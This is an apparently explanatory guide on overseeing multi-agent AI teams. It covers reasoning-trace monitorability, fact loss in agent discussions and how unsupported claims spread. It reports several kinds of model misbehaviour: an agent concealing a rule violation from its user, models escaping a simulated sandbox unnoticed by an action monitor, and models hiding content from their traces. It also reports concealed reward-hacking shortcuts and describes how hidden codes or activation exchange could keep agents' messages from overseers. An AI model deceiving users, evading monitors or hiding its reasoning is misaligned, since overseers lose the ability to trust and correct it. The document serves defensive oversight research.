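Text takes up little space. A token is about four bytes, so the 27 million tokens used by Anthropic's 45 agents in their search for security flaws would fill about 110 megabytes. The log becomes much larger if the software saves an agent's whole context at every step instead of only what is new. For an agent whose context grows steadily to 200,000 tokens over 100 steps, that would mean saving about 10 million tokens. Files and screenshots that tools return can take up even more space.

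Reading the record is much harder than storing it. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 1,350 hours to read 27 million tokens. In practice, another model has to do most of the reading and pass a small part of the record to people.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is faithful if it shows what drives the model's answer or action. *Technical primer* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, defines the more practical concept of monitorability as how well an observer can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

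A trace can be unfaithful and still useful to a monitor. Suppose the server agent writes that it will install the update without asking because the rule about downtime is probably out of date. The real cause may be a habit of finishing tasks quickly that it acquired in training. Even if so, a monitor can still see from the trace that the agent is about to break the rule. Conversely, a trace that contains only "Proceed with installation" may omit none of the model's reasoning, yet give a monitor no warning.

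Researchers often test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful by adding a hint to a question and, if the model follows the hint, checking whether the trace mentions it. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports that every Claude model tested, along with twenty other models, was more faithful when the hint it followed was wrong than when it was right. That is mildly reassuring, because an overseer most needs to know about a hint that has misled the model. However, there were often few examples with correct hints.

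To measure monitorability, researchers have a monitor read traces from runs in which they know whether the agent misbehaved. *Monitoring Monitorability*, from OpenAI, calculates a score by multiplying the share of bad runs that the monitor flags by the share of good runs that it passes. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad runs and passes 90% of the good ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it passes none of the good runs. The score depends on both the agent and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise it without any change in the agent.

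Many operators never see the original reasoning traces. Recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in the hint tests exposed only summaries. A summary can omit a hesitation or detail that a monitor needs, so the record should state whether each trace is original or summarised.

### Comparing private reasoning with public messages

The overseer pairs each message with the trace that the same agent wrote to itself just before sending it. A monitor then lists the factual claims in both and looks for claims that the agent dropped, changed or stated with more certainty in the message. For example, the database agent might write in its trace that last night's backup failed and the newest usable copy is three days old, but write in its message only that "a backup is available".

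This mismatch proves that the agent had a critical fact in its context and didn't pass it on, which is enough reason to hold the installation, whatever the cause. It doesn't prove that the agent meant to deceive anyone, because the agent may have shortened its message badly or assumed that the others already knew. Traces also contain ideas that an agent considers and rejects, so a claim that appears only in the trace may be one the agent no longer holds. In a negotiation, the agent may legitimately withhold its employer's highest price.

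The evidence of concealment is stronger when the agent also writes in its trace about hiding something. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its trace, the agent identified the rule it had to follow and a way to comply, but it broke the rule anyway. It then wrote about concealing this from the user, and did so in its final answer. This is a single case, but bad summarising can't easily explain it.

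Results for one model may not hold for the next. In tests of whether models would continue an act of sabotage, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading compared with its own traces. Opus 4.7 didn't appear to do this.

A trace that matches the message can still be wrong or incomplete. If the database agent misread the date of the backup, both will contain the same mistake. The agent may also have done the important reasoning without writing it down.

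### How monitorability is changing

When a task requires long reasoning, a model usually needs the trace as working memory, which is much of why traces are useful to a monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended that developers invest in monitoring traces but warned that the opportunity might be fragile. Evidence from late 2026 supports the warning.

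UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) compiles results from pre-release tests of models. One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to figures reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best of the models tested earlier.

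Other measurements also show a large jump. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks. It found that models like GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take people about three minutes, with 50% reliability and no reasoning trace. That time had roughly doubled every year since 2019, and at that pace it would take more than three years to reach 30 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure for GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in the same year as GPT-5.5, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model solved nearly everything in the test suite. Skill at test questions doesn't translate directly into skill at planning an action, but these times give an idea of how much reasoning a trace could leave out.

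UK AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning traces. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up in traces tens of thousands of words long. The tests don't measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

The result is less reassuring than the one in OpenAI's March 2026 paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Even then, Gemini 3.1 Pro was an exception that nobody had noticed. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that it had stronger control over its trace than any model available in October 2026, but the test for this didn't exist when it came out.

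**Evading an action monitor.** In a third experiment, UK AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. The monitor saw the agents' actions but not their traces. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate for the newest model tested, identified only by a code name, was 32%.

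The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed in about 16%. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly every attempt when an escape required the most complex actions.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what in training makes models better at reasoning without a trace and at controlling what the trace contains. It uses these two abilities as indirect measures of monitorability.

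The first improves as the base model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 8, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity because it makes models more capable, so the loss of monitorability comes partly from ordinary progress. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and training on text written by other models can increase control over the trace. The study calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

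**Training on written reasoning.** Training can make a trace less informative if it puts pressure on the reasoning as well as the result. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates this effect from an existing run where this happened, looking at shortcuts, or ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended.

According to the passage Cheng quotes from the report, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the traces over the run, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that searched traces for suspicious words would have reported an improvement. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning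 caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and separate from any model Google released, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Even training that judges only final answers can affect traces, because the same model writes both. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports this effect in a small model, Qwen3-4B. An operator who doesn't train models can cause a milder version of the problem by repeatedly adjusting the agents' instructions until the monitor stops raising alarms. The new instructions may have made the traces less informative without making the agents behave better. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

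Developers may be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its trace carries information about its answer. They tried it on three models whose traces had become harder to monitor, in one case because the model had learned to write in compressed form. Monitorability improved in all three. The method needs no monitor during training, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. Most operators can't train the model themselves, so they would have to rely on the developer to apply the method.

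### Messages that people cannot read

The risks of multi-agent systems that Reid and colleagues list include communication that drifts beyond what people can understand. The drift can begin harmlessly, because agents that have worked together for hours share enough context to shorten their messages. The database agent might write "BK-3, fmt 1-way, ok 23", meaning that the backup is three days old, the format change can't be reversed, and the installation can go ahead at 11 p.m. A manager reading this would probably notice only the "ok" and miss the warnings about the backup and the format change.

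Message forms with fixed fields, such as "age of newest backup", prevent much of this. For free text, the operator can ask a person or agent that has not seen the conversation to restate the message in plain words. If the restatement omits the age of the backup, the message should go back to its sender before anyone acts on it. The team can also keep a list of its abbreviations in the record so later readers don't have to guess what they mean.

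Hidden codes are harder to find because the text looks normal. Two agents could give an ordinary phrase a second meaning, and this restatement test would recover only the ordinary one. The operator can have another model rephrase each message before delivery, which tends to break codes that depend on exact wording. But rephrasing can also change a number or weaken a rule, so the record must keep both the original and the rephrased message.

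Two agents running on the same model could in principle also communicate without words, by exchanging activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. This would save the work of converting them to text and back, but the log would then contain numbers that nobody can read, and any translation would be an estimate by another program. Agents can't do this through an ordinary commercial interface that accepts and returns only text. An operator who runs downloaded models can choose whether to allow it, and should at least require every fact and instruction behind an irreversible action to appear in text.

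Some of this processing may already be moving inside individual models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes a model's internal numbers through the same layers repeatedly. This design lets a model do more computation before it writes each token, and none of that computation appears in the trace.

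### The case for monitoring actions alone

Given these problems, an operator might reasonably ignore the traces and monitor only actions. Actions cause the harm, and software can record them without relying on the agent's account. Commands and their outputs are also less likely than traces to reveal private thoughts about customers or an employer's bargaining limits. If developers don't use traces for oversight, they have less reason to train models to produce traces that look good.

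But actions can be ambiguous, and traces often help to interpret them. METR, which tests the abilities of AI models, gave agents a side task to complete without a monitor noticing. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports that letting the monitor read GPT-5's traces raised the share of side tasks it caught by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's traces, but monitors also caught it very often from its actions alone, so there was less room to improve.

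Without traces, the outcome depended on how capable the agent was relative to the monitor. An operator who watches only actions may therefore need a stronger monitor every time the agents improve. UK AISI's sandbox results also show how much action monitoring can miss, although the institute didn't measure how many of those escapes the traces would have revealed.

Actions also come late in the process, as the update example showed. The installation command looks the same whether the manager approved it or an agent persuaded itself to ignore the rule. Before the command runs, the messages and traces can show which of these happened.

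It is better to enforce firm limits on actions and use traces as extra evidence. The installation command should stay blocked until the software finds a valid approval, however convincing the agent's reasoning looks. A worrying trace can justify stopping an action that the limits allow, but a harmless-looking trace should never justify allowing an action that they block.

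## Checking that important facts survive the discussion

Once a record exists, an overseer can check whether the facts that should settle a question are still part of the discussion when the agents are ready to act. In the software-update example, those are the eight facts divided among the four agents. Psychologists found in the 1980s that groups of people often fail to share facts that only one member knows, and teams of AI agents have the same weakness.

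### Hidden profiles

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In 18 groups, every member read all of these points. In 38 others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. They also read only some of B's and C's bad points. Together the four members still had all the information, but most members preferred B or C before the discussion.

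Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, but the facts that only individual members know would reveal the right one if the group put them together. With full information, 83% of the groups chose A, compared with 18% with a hidden profile, although the students had heard that other members might know things they didn't. The seven hidden-profile groups that chose A all happened to include at least two members who preferred it from the start.

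Shared facts come up more often partly because more people can mention them. If each of four members has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time, because the probability that all four leave it out is 0.7⁴, or 24%. Preferences add to the imbalance, because people tend to mention facts that support the option they already favour, and the shared facts have shaped what they favour. After the discussion, students in the hidden-profile groups remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had read beforehand, but hardly any more of the bad points.

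A long discussion can add very little if it mostly covers facts that every member already knows. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had three-person groups choose between two professors for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

### The same task with AI agents

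Anthropic tested groups of four agents on hidden-profile tasks, in which the relevant facts are split among the agents. Each group discussed two options in a decision such as hiring someone or buying a property, then voted. In 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, while groups running on the other models did so 17–36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time, so the models could reason from the facts once they had them. According to Anthropic, success requires an agent to recognise that its own fact is decisive and press it, and the others to trust that agent over the apparent consensus.

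In an earlier benchmark of 65 such tasks, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, found that teams were right 30.1% of the time on average across 15 models, against 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. They then tried several procedures on 18 of the tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1: right answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash: right answers |
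|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises what the others have disclosed each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two rounds of exchanging facts, then a decision | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent reveals all its information in its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The last row shows that the agents could combine the facts but mostly failed to state them. In the third, milder procedure, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the leading option may be wrong. Before voting, each agent names the strongest evidence and what is still uncertain.

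Other remedies helped less. On three tasks, telling agents to share all information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 47%. Telling one agent to dissent raised it to 49%, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 89% to 31%. Larger teams also seemed to gain less from discussion, which raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven, although there were only a few tasks of either size.

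It isn't clear that more capable models will solve the problem by themselves. Anthropic found that performance rose with model intelligence, but Li, Naito and Shirado found that versions of GPT-5 did little better in teams than smaller models. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) give one possible reason in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*. They measured how often agents shared enough facts to determine the answer, and how often the team then answered correctly. A team's accuracy is roughly the product of the two rates, so a team that shares enough facts half the time and then answers correctly 90% of the time will be right about 45% of the time. Models that reason at length used the shared facts better than the weaker GPT-4o-mini, but they tended to share only the facts that supported their own answers. This selection may have mattered more than it would in free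 conversation, because each agent could share at most one private fact per message.

### Following facts from round to round

A hidden-profile test shows whether a team reached the right answer. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DelibTrace, which tracks individual facts through a discussion and also works for questions with no agreed answer. The researchers applied it to 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 news stories, each with a yes-or-no question.

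GPT-5 first splits the background of each case into atomic facts, short statements that each express one piece of information and make sense alone. For example, "The backup failed and the spare server is away" would become two facts. GPT-5 then merges overlapping facts and removes minor ones, which leaves about 12 per moral dispute and 16 per news story. Finally, it marks about eight facts per case as critical because they could influence the answer.

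Next, GPT-5 sorts the facts into four overlapping, incomplete sets to imitate people who each know part of a story. Each agent receives one set and an assigned stance, yes or no, and writes an opening post that mentions all its facts. In each of three rounds, the agents read other agents' posts and rewrite their own as a single paragraph. Their instructions are to keep the facts they know as far as possible.

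The researchers compared three communication patterns. In the fully connected pattern, every agent reads every other agent's posts. In a chain, each agent reads only its immediate neighbours' posts. In a binary tree, each agent reads the posts of the agent above it and up to two agents below it.

After each round, GPT-5 checks which of the original facts each post still expresses. The researchers turn the result into a score with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets have in common by the number that appear in either:

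*J*(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|

For the whole team's score, *X* contains the facts that the agents started with, and *Y* contains the facts that appear in at least one post after the round. Since GPT-5 can only pick facts from the original list, the score is the share of those facts that at least one agent still mentions. If five of the eight critical facts in the update example survive, the score is 5/8, or 0.625.

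Disagreement has its own measure, stance entropy. If *p*(*s*) is the share of agents that take stance *s*, then

*H* = −Σ *p*(*s*) ln *p*(*s*)

where the sum runs over the possible stances. If two agents want to install the update tonight and two want to wait, the entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5), or 0.693, the highest value possible with two stances. A three-to-one split gives 0.562, and unanimity gives zero.

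The next table shows the team score for critical facts after three rounds. All the teams started at or very near 1.

| Model | Moral disputes: fully connected | Moral disputes: tree | Moral disputes: chain | News: fully connected | News: tree | News: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.465 | 0.353 | 0.360 | 0.322 | 0.276 | 0.273 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.767 | 0.774 | 0.775 | 0.648 | 0.619 | 0.632 |
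| Qwen 3.5 | 0.783 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

The choice of model mattered much more than the communication pattern. GPT-4.1 lost over half of the critical facts in every setting, and its stance entropy fell from round to round. When GPT-4.1 agents rewrote their posts three times without reading anyone else's, their retention of critical facts on news stories fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 68 points in a fully connected discussion. Most of the loss therefore came from reading and answering other agents, with some due to rewriting alone.

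The setup probably makes the loss larger than it would be in many real teams. The prompt for the later rounds doesn't repeat the agent's original facts, so a fact that every agent leaves out of its posts may be lost permanently. Agents that share a full transcript could look it up. GPT-4.1 may also have done worst because it writes more briefly. When asked to describe news articles briefly, it wrote 87 words on average, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

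DelibTrace also scores each agent on its own facts, but this score is harder to interpret because it falls when an agent learns new ones. In one dispute, a woman asks whether she would be wrong to stop reminding her boyfriend about his expired passport and let him miss their holiday. One agent started with six facts and ended with two of them, plus one it had picked up from the others. It had kept a third of its facts, but its score was 2/7, or 0.286, because the new fact counts in the denominator. By the same formula, a security agent that kept both its facts about the update and learned the other six would score only 2/8. An overseer should therefore use the team score.

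**Human checks.** Three people checked samples of GPT-5's labels and the agents' posts. They agreed with the labels in 98% of cases on which stance a post took and in 90% on which facts it contained. On which of two facts was critical, they agreed with the labels in 76.7% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement among the three on this question was moderate, at 0.541 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Deciding which facts are critical is therefore the least reliable part of the method, and an operator who lists critical facts will face the same difficulty.

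**Remedies.** Wan and colleagues told some agents to be open-minded and others to be stubborn. Stubborn agents kept disagreeing for longer, but neither instruction had much effect on how many facts survived, so lasting disagreement doesn't show that a team has kept its evidence. The researchers also found that, on news stories, teams combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 35.7% for teams of three GPT models. They take this as a sign that mixing models slows the loss of facts. However, fully connected teams that used only one of these three models kept 56.2% on average, and the Gemini-only and Qwen-only teams both did better than the mixed teams. Most of the apparent benefit may therefore come from replacing GPT models with models that keep more facts.

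### Is the loss just summarising?

A summary is supposed to leave things out. Once the agents have agreed to wait because the newest backup is three days old, they don't need to repeat that last night's backup failed. Wan and colleagues accept that some compression is necessary but don't say how much loss is acceptable. Their scoring is also strict, since it counts a fact as lost if a post expresses only part of it.

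But several of their results are hard to explain as good summarising. They used GPT-5 to judge whether the facts that survived anywhere in the team would significantly mislead a reader about the case. The answer was yes in about a third of cases after one round, and in 64.5% of the moral disputes and 58.4% of the news stories after three. The surviving facts also tended to be more general than the lost ones, averaging 2.73 against 2.33 on a scale from 1 (specific) to 5 (abstract).

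The researchers then selected disputes that people agreed on and that a single model judged correctly from the full account. After a discussion, the team's majority was wrong on 19.2% of them. Lost facts are a plausible cause, but the stances the researchers assigned at the start could also have pushed teams towards wrong answers.

Summaries also lose some kinds of content more often than others. When a long session fills an agent's context, the software often replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do six times more often than descriptions of what to build. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), the summary omitted a condition the user had set and described the job only as deleting promotional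 and spam emails. The paper's remedy is a separate program that extracts such conditions and stores them outside the summary.

Critical facts can be protected the same way. The agents can then make their summaries as short as they like, provided someone checks the decision against the full list of facts. An operator can also test a summary by giving it to one fresh agent and the full list to another. If the two agents recommend different actions, the summary has left out something important.

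### A procedure for live use

These results suggest a procedure for a team about to take a consequential action. The studies support individual steps but don't test the procedure as a whole.

1. Before the discussion, each agent sends everything it knows about the decision to a list that software keeps. A person who understands the work merges duplicates and marks the critical facts.
2. The software stores the exact wording of each fact with its source and time, and the agents cannot edit it.
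3. The agents receive the list and discuss it. After each round, a model outside the team marks each critical fact as present, changed or missing. "About twenty minutes" counts as changed if it has become "briefly".
4. If a fact is changed or missing, the software sends the original wording to all the agents again.
5. Before the action, the same model compares the final proposal with the list. The software holds the action if the proposal omits a critical fact without giving a reason, and a person decides what to do.

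The first step is to have the agents send the facts themselves, as in the full-disclosure experiment, which had the best results. An opinion or a probability may not carry the information the others need. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. If each reports only the probability that they match, both will say 50% and neither will learn anything. In a test with orders and products, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

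Suppose that at 8 p.m. two of the four agents want to install the update tonight and two want to wait. Twenty minutes later all four want to install it, and their summary contains facts 1, 3, 5, 7 and 8 from the table of what each agent knew. Stance entropy has fallen from 0.693 to zero, and the fact score is 0.625. The agreement is a concern because three facts disappeared as the agents reached it. The missing facts are that a filter blocks the known attack, that the spare server is absent and that last night's backup failed. Someone who reads only the summary could think that the attack is urgent, the spare server will take over and last night's backup is available.

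If facts 1, 3 and 7 had disappeared instead, the score would be the same, but the team would still have the information that it couldn't safely undo the update and that the spare server was away. An alarm should therefore list each missing fact, and a team should not pass just because its score is above a threshold.

An agent can also have a fact and fail to use it. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, an agent received a complete table of 1,024 entries but answered only 22 of 25 questions about single entries correctly. When it was allowed to reason for longer, it answered all 25 correctly. For the most important facts, the overseer can ask the agents to write down what follows from each one, such as "the spare server is away, so installation means downtime".

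### What a real deployment may lack

Above all, the procedure needs a list of critical facts before the discussion starts. Researchers have one because they wrote the task or processed a finished text. In real work, agents discover facts along the way. For example, the database agent might open a log and find that the backup failed. The software would have to add such facts to the list from tool outputs while the discussion continues. The list would still miss any fact that nobody had looked for, and the listed facts could be false even if the score were perfect.

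An operator who can put all the critical facts in one list should first try giving that list to a single agent. In Anthropic's test, a single agent with all the facts did nearly perfectly, so a discussion may be unnecessary. A team still makes sense when the material is too large for one context, or when the facts belong to organisations that won't share everything with one another. In the second case, the agents can't reveal all they know at the start, and a neutral party may have to hold the list.

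Without a list, the overseer can still watch for signs that a discussion has stopped producing new evidence. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that estimates how much each new message repeats earlier ones and how much useful evidence it adds. The controller treats a consensus as premature if the agents' average confidence in one answer passes 70% early in the discussion while the latest message adds little. It can then ask the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer, or the agent that has spoken least to provide a new fact.

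On hidden-profile tasks with 12 models, a version with simple fixed rules averaged 83% accuracy, compared with 26% when agents took turns in a fixed order. Removing the step that asks the less-heard agents for facts hurt performance the most. The method takes a lot of compute because it tries every possible next step before choosing one. Also, every agent in these tasks has a private clue, whereas a quiet agent in a real team may have nothing to add.

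Similar prompting seems to help people. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), human groups with a language model as facilitator disclosed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. A team with no list can still copy the easiest part of this by having the software ask each agent, before the vote, for one relevant fact that nobody has mentioned yet.

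## Checking that a conclusion is supported

Agents can add claims of their own even when every critical fact stays in the discussion. In the software-update example, suppose the team wants to know whether it could undo the update. The database agent knows that last night's backup failed, but has written only that "a backup is available". The server agent replies that last night's backup "should be fine". The security agent repeats this as "last night's backup is fine". The customer agent sees two agents agreeing and tells the manager that "the backup was verified". Each message differs only slightly from the one before, but no agent has tested a backup.

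The guess became an accepted fact because one agent repeated it without saying it was a guess, and another counted the repetition as confirmation. Experiments have reproduced both errors.

### How a guess becomes a fact

Software can drop a qualification even when no agent does. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products that condense conversations into short statements for an agent to use later. When a user casually mentioned that Alice had become an administrator, both stored the remark as a plain fact about her access rights. A simpler store that kept the original words did not turn the remark into a fact.

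Kwon then gave five models the same false claim in different wordings and had them decide on access requests. When told that Alice was an administrator, the models wrongly granted 81% of requests, even if no source was given. When told she was "probably" one, the two Claude models granted none and the other three granted 24–40%. Adding "reportedly" helped little, because most of the models treated the claim as a plain statement.

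Repeating a claim can make a model more likely to accept it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested models on false claims about invented people, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one news report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. For phi4, another small model, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one story did not significantly change the results for either model.

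Gemini 2.5 Pro did follow the note, and its acceptance of the three reprints fell from 76% to zero. But when the three reports used different wording, it accepted every claim, and it still accepted 36% when a note identified them as rewrites of one story. The results for reworded reports are more worrying for a team, because agents usually rephrase one another's claims instead of copying them.

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models notice that several pages depend on one source. In each of 100 cases, five web pages made the same claim about a fictional subject, all leading back to one weak origin, such as a forum post whose anonymous writer admitted to guessing. In a second test, every page had the same neutral style, and only the citations changed, so that the pages led back to either one origin or two independent ones. The table shows how often five of the twelve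 models presented the claim as established.

| Model | One weak origin | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 4% | 93% |

Sonnet 4.6's perfect result in the first column came from reacting to the forum writer's admission. When the origin sounded neutral, Sonnet accepted more than half of the claims that rested on a single source. Only GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's o3 changed their answers much when the citations alone changed.

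In July 2026, a false belief about their grader spread among OpenAI's agents. It gained support from the agents' confirmations, which *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes as the same belief passed on.

### How errors spread through a team

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) calls this spread "hallucination amplification" when it starts with something a model made up. In the paper's example, three agents write a biography of the computer scientist David S. Johnson. In the first round, one agent wrongly states that his doctorate was in computer science, and the other two don't mention the field. In the second round, all three make this error.

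The researchers ran teams of four agents three times on 100 questions from each of four tests. They left some teams undisturbed and planted errors in others, either by corrupting one agent in the first round or by altering messages in transit between agents.

Their remedy removes the agent whose response is most unusual. After each round, software converts every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and records which agents read it. A neural network learns to compress and rebuild this information. The response it rebuilds worst is the most unusual one, so before the next round the software drops the agent that wrote it. The network can learn without examples of known errors.

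The table gives the percentage of correct answers on mathematics with GPT-4o. DyLAN is an existing method for organising a team and has no special defence against errors.

| Condition | Ordinary debate | DyLAN | GUARDIAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted errors | 52.3 | 76.4 | 78.5 |
| One corrupted agent | 45.2 | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| Corrupted messages | 51.1 | 76.3 | 78.4 |

GUARDIAN beat ordinary debate by more than 25 points, but DyLAN achieved most of that gain without looking for errors. These results measure the spread of errors only indirectly, through the team's final accuracy. The paper's model assumes that the number of agents holding a false claim never falls. This is too pessimistic because debates also correct mistakes. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) proposes measuring recovery from errors as well as their amplification.

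Removing the odd one out can also remove an agent that is right. In tests with GPT-3.5-turbo, between 8% and 31% of removals were mistaken, depending on the questions and the type of error. Zhou and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the remaining agents can do the same work. That holds when every agent has the same information. But in the update example, the database agent is the most likely to stand out, and it is the only one that knows the backup failed.

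### Why more suspicion is not enough

Anthropic tested whether models can work out which source to distrust. An agent called the listener makes ten to fifteen decisions about a world it cannot observe, such as which route to take. It relies on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lies at a fixed rate about things that matter to the decisions. Nobody warns the listener, but the scouts' reports overlap, so a lie will eventually contradict an honest report.

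Anthropic compared the models with two fixed policies. "Trust everyone" averages all the reports, including the liar's. "Learn who lies" ignores the liar as soon as two other scouts have contradicted it, which shows how well a perfect detector would do. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between "Trust everyone" and "Learn who lies".

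The second policy works because each scout reports what it observed itself. In a team, two agents that contradict the database agent may have read the same message, and the policy would then single out the database agent as the liar.

Making agents more suspicious of everything would make a group in Anthropic's hidden-profile tasks less likely to believe the one agent with the decisive fact. Kwon's experiment shows the extreme case, in which agents told not to trust the stored memory passed every decision to a person, even when the memory was correct. When three of the models could also check a reliable directory, they decided every case correctly and escalated none.

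Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's tests, so a model can get better at deciding whom to believe without becoming more suspicious overall. Anthropic also found that every model it tested understood in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but that the models often failed to act on this without prompting. An operator should therefore make the check a fixed part of the team's work.

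### Tracing a claim to its evidence

The following procedure uses the record of the deliberation to check a conclusion before the team acts on it. The experiments support several of the steps, but nobody has tested the whole procedure. Each step includes what it would reveal about the claim "the backup was verified".

1. **List the claims the action depends on.** A claim belongs on the list if the team would act differently were it false. The plan to install the update at 11 p.m. depends on being able to undo it, so the backup belongs on the list. "Verified" should become several smaller claims: that last night's backup finished, that someone tested it, and that it passed.

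2. **Trace each claim to a tool output, document or observation.** The overseer starts from the summary and works backwards. The customer agent relied on the security agent, which relied on the server agent, which relied on the message that "a backup is available". The log contains no command that tested a backup. An agent's statement that a test passed would not fill this gap. *PCM* (2026), a proposed message format, requires evidence of such events from a party other than the agent, because a signature on a message proves only who sent it.

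3. **Count independent sources, not repetitions.** The server and security agents look like two witnesses, but the log of messages shows that both depend on the database agent's message. That message doesn't mention last night or a test, so the number of sources for "verified" is zero. Comparing the wording of messages is a poor substitute for this log. The software that Metales and colleagues used to find copied news stories linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that a language model had rewritten.

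4. **Mark inference as inference.** "Should be fine" was the server agent's inference from the existence of a backup. A label such as "inferred, not tested" should travel with the claim in a fixed field that agents cannot rewrite.

5. **Test whether the conclusion follows.** Suppose the log did show that the backup program finished without an error. That would support the claim that a backup exists, but not that the team could restore the appointments from it. Even a successful test of the backup would not justify installing the update at 11 p.m., because a person must still approve the downtime.

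6. **Look for evidence that would overturn the claim.** If last night's backup had failed, the backup program would probably have recorded an error, so the overseer asks it directly. It reports the failure and gives the age of the newest usable copy as three days. The claim is now known to be false, and the software sends the correction to every agent that read the summary and reopens the decision.

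If the last step had found nothing, the claim would still have no support, and the team should plan as if nobody had tested the backup.

The fixed label in step 4 has the best experimental support. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly about the sources in their 100 weak cases, it identified the problem in 97. When it wrote a summary and then answered from that summary alone, it presented the claim as established in 76 cases. With its own label attached to the summary, it did so in 3. With correct labels from Opus, four cheaper models accepted none of the weak claims and all of the well-supported ones.

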